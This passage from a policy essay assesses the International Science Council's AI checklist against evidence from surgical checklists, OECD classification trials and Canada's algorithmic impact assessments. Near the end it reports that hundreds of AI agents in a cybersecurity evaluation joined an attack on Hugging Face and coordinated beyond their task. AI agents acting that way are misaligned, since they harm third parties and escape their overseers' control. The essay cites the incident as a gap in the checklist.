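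The panel's task resembles the one Gluckman described, since both require independent scientists to keep assessing a fast-moving technology. The panel's may be narrower, depending on what the scientists who approached him had in mind. It synthesises existing research in annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. It doesn't approve products, so a regulator with questions about a particular hospital's triage software would still have to investigate that software.

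Setting up the panel was politically difficult. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over the panel's independence. The developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and guiding the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The ISC could have chosen its own experts without such negotiations, but it would not have had the General Assembly's mandate.

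The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions neither the ISC nor its checklist. The panel arranged its findings under seven headings of its own, which range from economic effects to child safety. Yet Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the UN envoy Gill both knew about the checklist from advising the ISC.

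An official working through the checklist could still use the panel's evidence, such as its findings on psychological dependency on AI for the question about over-reliance. The panel also reports in its summary that dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI are already in use and that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work in practice, which is a reason for caution about adding another.

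## Does a broad checklist improve decisions about AI?

Nobody outside the ISC appears to have published an evaluation of the guide. ITP and Wright only described it, and the International Political Science Association reposted the ISC's call for comments on the draft.

Two later works that might have mentioned the guide also leave it out. In *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) name nine earlier frameworks and build a new one from three of them. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a former research lead for the UN advisory body, discusses how the EU, the US standards agency NIST and MIT sort AI risks. Neither omission is much of a criticism, because Bhalla and colleagues were continuing a project that had reviewed existing frameworks in 2023, before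 the guide came out, and Fournier-Tombs was giving examples rather than a full list.

The ISC describes its taxonomy as "validated", but the consultation showed at most that experts found the list sensible. The ISC has published no study testing the stronger claims that two officials assessing the same system reach similar answers, or that officials who use the list make better decisions.

Bhalla and colleagues were more candid about their own framework, writing that they did not know how effective it was because no organisation had tested or adopted it. They also included an efficacy study as one of its steps, so that users would later check whether developers had changed their practices. The ISC could easily have included a similar step.

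Without direct evidence, the best guide to the checklist's likely value is the record of comparable tools.

### Surgical checklists

Gluckman's comparison with a pilot's checklist is easiest to judge in medicine, where researchers have measured what happened after hospitals adopted checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

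*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared the results of surgery at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 after it, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, though, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

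Results were much weaker when a whole health system adopted checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) looked at more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital began using a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither fall was statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklists may still have helped, but an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals looks very unlikely in Ontario.

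Several things may explain the difference. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals had also volunteered for a study and had local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas the Ontario hospitals were responding to a provincial policy that required them to report publicly how often they used theirs. They reported very high use, but a hospital can report that a team completed the checklist without knowing whether its members were listening.

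The surgical list mostly helps a team remember steps it already knows, such as giving an antibiotic the patient may need before the first cut and counting the sponges afterwards. A nurse can say in seconds whether each step has been done, and if it hasn't, the team knows what to do. But an official usually can't answer the ISC's question about public discourse by remembering something, because nobody knows the answer yet.

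The comparison has some value because the surgical list also includes a few open prompts. Before the first cut, for example, the surgeon tells the team about any critical or unexpected steps. The ISC's questions could start the same kind of conversation among the lawyers, engineers and social workers on a project. They could also help a team avoid overlooking a whole subject, such as the effect of a new service on people without smartphones. The surgical studies give some reason to hope for this, but the ISC's list has about four times as many items and no fixed moment when everyone has to stop and go through them.

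### How consistently people classify AI systems

The OECD classification framework, the source of about half the ISC's criteria, has much better evidence behind it. An early version was one of four frameworks in an experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to the OECD, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one framework to use in classifying a few real AI systems. Because the systems were the same for every framework, the researchers could tell whether a framework itself was causing confusion.

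More than 360 people took part in the survey between September and December 2020, producing over 1,800 classifications. The think tank CSET judged these for both consistency and accuracy in *Classifying AI Systems*. Checking accuracy matters because people can agree with each other and still be wrong. According to CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument*, half of the respondents worked without a rubric explaining the categories, so the researchers could see whether the explanation helped.

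The OECD then tested its own framework further. Its published notes (OECD, 2021) describe more than 100 additional classifications by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In a public consultation, the OECD (2021) invited people to classify a real system in an online survey that took 5 to 15 minutes. It also asked whether users could apply the core criteria "consistently & reliably", a question the ISC did not investigate for its own list.

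People agreed more when classifying specific applications than when classifying general-purpose systems. A welfare ministry should therefore get more consistent answers about its own chatbot than about large language models as a whole. The result supports Gluckman's advice to ask the questions in a specific context, but gives less support to the ISC's suggestion that people could also use the checklist to assess whole platforms.

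In slides from its consultation, the OECD (2021) marked some criteria as optional because users might find them difficult to answer. The ISC, by contrast, asked users to examine all 74. Tolan, Hupont and colleagues (2022), who work at the European Commission's research centre but were giving their individual views, thought that less technical readers could understand the OECD framework as it was. In *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems*, they added that having two versions might mislead people.

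The evidence covers only part of the ISC's checklist, and mostly the easier part. Two people can look up whether a model is open-source and will probably give the same answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would agree on the ISC's questions about social cohesion or the power of nation-states. I expect they would agree much less, because those questions ask for predictions and value judgements. The OECD's tests also didn't measure whether classifying a system improved anyone's decisions about it.

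### Canada's compulsory assessment

Canada's federal government has a tool more closely tied to actual decisions. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using a system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The assessment is an online questionnaire with roughly 100 questions, about as many as the ISC's.

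The main difference is that the answers earn points. Some questions measure risk, such as how a decision would affect someone's rights, health or income and whether the effects would be reversible. Others cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, for example by consulting people or checking the quality of its data. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels:

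| Level | Risk score | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system, without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | A human |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements, including for explanations, outside review and approval. The directive makes a senior official responsible for completing the assessment, and the department must publish the results.

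Scoring has its own problems. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has 15% deducted from its risk score. For example, a system for deciding benefit claims that scores 55% would drop from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the precautions work, but the department earns the points by saying that it has taken them. The size of the deduction is also a policy judgement, and setting it at 15% makes it look more precise than it is.

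The published assessments also appear to cover only a small part of the government's use of AI. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them in the federal government. Departments had published only about 20 assessments by then. In November 2025 the government released its own register, with around 400 AI systems. Departments may not have broken the rules, because the directive does not apply to older systems or to tools that play no part in administrative decisions. But the figures show that a compulsory assessment can still miss most of the systems a government uses.

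It is harder to say what the assessments achieve, because a count of published forms doesn't show whether an answer led a department to change, delay or drop a system. Researchers would need to know how projects looked before the assessment, or compare them with similar projects that weren't assessed. No audit or study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. So there is little evidence that even a tool with scores, duties and a responsible official improves decisions, and the ISC's checklist has none of those features.

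### The case against a broad list, and the replies

The most obvious complaint is that the ISC does not rank its criteria, so a question about whether the data follow a standard format has the same status as one about human rights.

The ISC replies that narrower lists lead people to overlook issues, and some evidence supports this. *Deciding how to respond* (Fourie, 2025) describes a comparison between 43 national AI strategies and the global indices that rank countries on AI. The indices gave too little space to social impact, which governments had discussed in their strategies. An official who relied on such indices might never ask about mental health or human contact. Ranking the criteria in advance would also be difficult, since energy use might be trivial for a small chatbot but central to a decision about a data centre.

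At ten minutes per criterion, a first pass through all 74 would also take a team only a little over 12 hours, which is not much for a ministry about to spend millions on a system. But in ten minutes the team could notice a question about mental health, not answer it. It would then have to choose a few issues to study properly, and the ISC gives no guidance on how to choose them.

Even a broad checklist requires choosing what to include. MIT's database of AI risks has grown to about 1,600 entries, according to The Global Observatory, so the ISC's 74 criteria are already a selection. The OECD also considered an option between an unranked list and a full score. In its 2021 slides, it identified characteristics that would show a system was not low-risk, including possible risks to human rights. The ISC could have marked a few such warning signs without ranking the rest.

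A more serious weakness, in my view, is that the checklist does not require anyone to do anything. It has no place for the name of the person who must answer a question, the evidence they need or the consequences of a bad answer. Two agencies could give the same answer to the question about mental health, one relying on a supplier's assurance and the other on a large randomised trial, and a minister reading the completed table might not be able to tell the difference.

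The International Science Council says in the guide that it intends only to provide a basis for assessments that governments and others might develop, not a system of regulation. Gluckman called the list "provisional" in his speech and said the report was not meant to be dogmatic or definitive. This is a fair defence on the question of authority, because a non-governmental body cannot make government officials responsible for anything, and countries divide such duties differently.

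It's less convincing as a reason for leaving the matter out altogether. The ISC could have suggested that each answer have a named author, a source and a review date, and left governments to decide who and when. Fourie's framework shows how an open discussion can still lead to a decision. Fourie argues that deliberation suits AI policy better than a purely technical assessment because the problems are complex and contested, which is a good argument for open questions like the ISC's. But the framework has separate stages for setting the rules, debating what a system means for society and making the decision, and the ISC's checklist helps mainly with the debate. In the final stage, policymakers close the discussion and become accountable for the result.

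People may also fill in the table just to show that they have done so. Ontario's hospitals reported very high use of their checklists without a clear fall in deaths, and a ministry could similarly write "low risk" 74 times without considering the risks. The ISC's open questions offer some protection, since a question like "Who are the primary stakeholders?" is difficult to answer with a tick. They are also more concrete than some official guidance. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact* (2026) points out that the international standard for AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, lists topics to cover but does not provide concrete questions.

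Because the checklist is voluntary, its users also have less reason to fake their answers. Someone who downloads the spreadsheet without being told to probably wants to learn from it. Users would have more reason to fake their answers if a government made the checklist compulsory, but that might be the only way to reach agencies that would rather avoid its questions.

The ISC has also not revised the list since April 2024. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The criteria on autonomy and human involvement would have pointed an assessor towards this kind of danger, but the list has no question about whether a system might act outside its assigned task or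 coordinate with other agents.

The checklist is easy to adapt, and many of its questions will probably last. Whatever the technology, officials will still need to know who is accountable for harm and whether people can opt out. Any published work on AI dates quickly. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* needed an added section on newer developments while it was still in peer review. But users have to know about a new danger before they can add a question on it, and those who already know about it need a list least.

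Keeping the questions current would not be enough, because a system can change after the assessment. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* makes this point about the EU AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents and keep monitoring high-risk systems once they are on the market. A ministry using the ISC's table could likewise review its answers after any serious incident, including incidents at other organisations, and add any question that would have helped.
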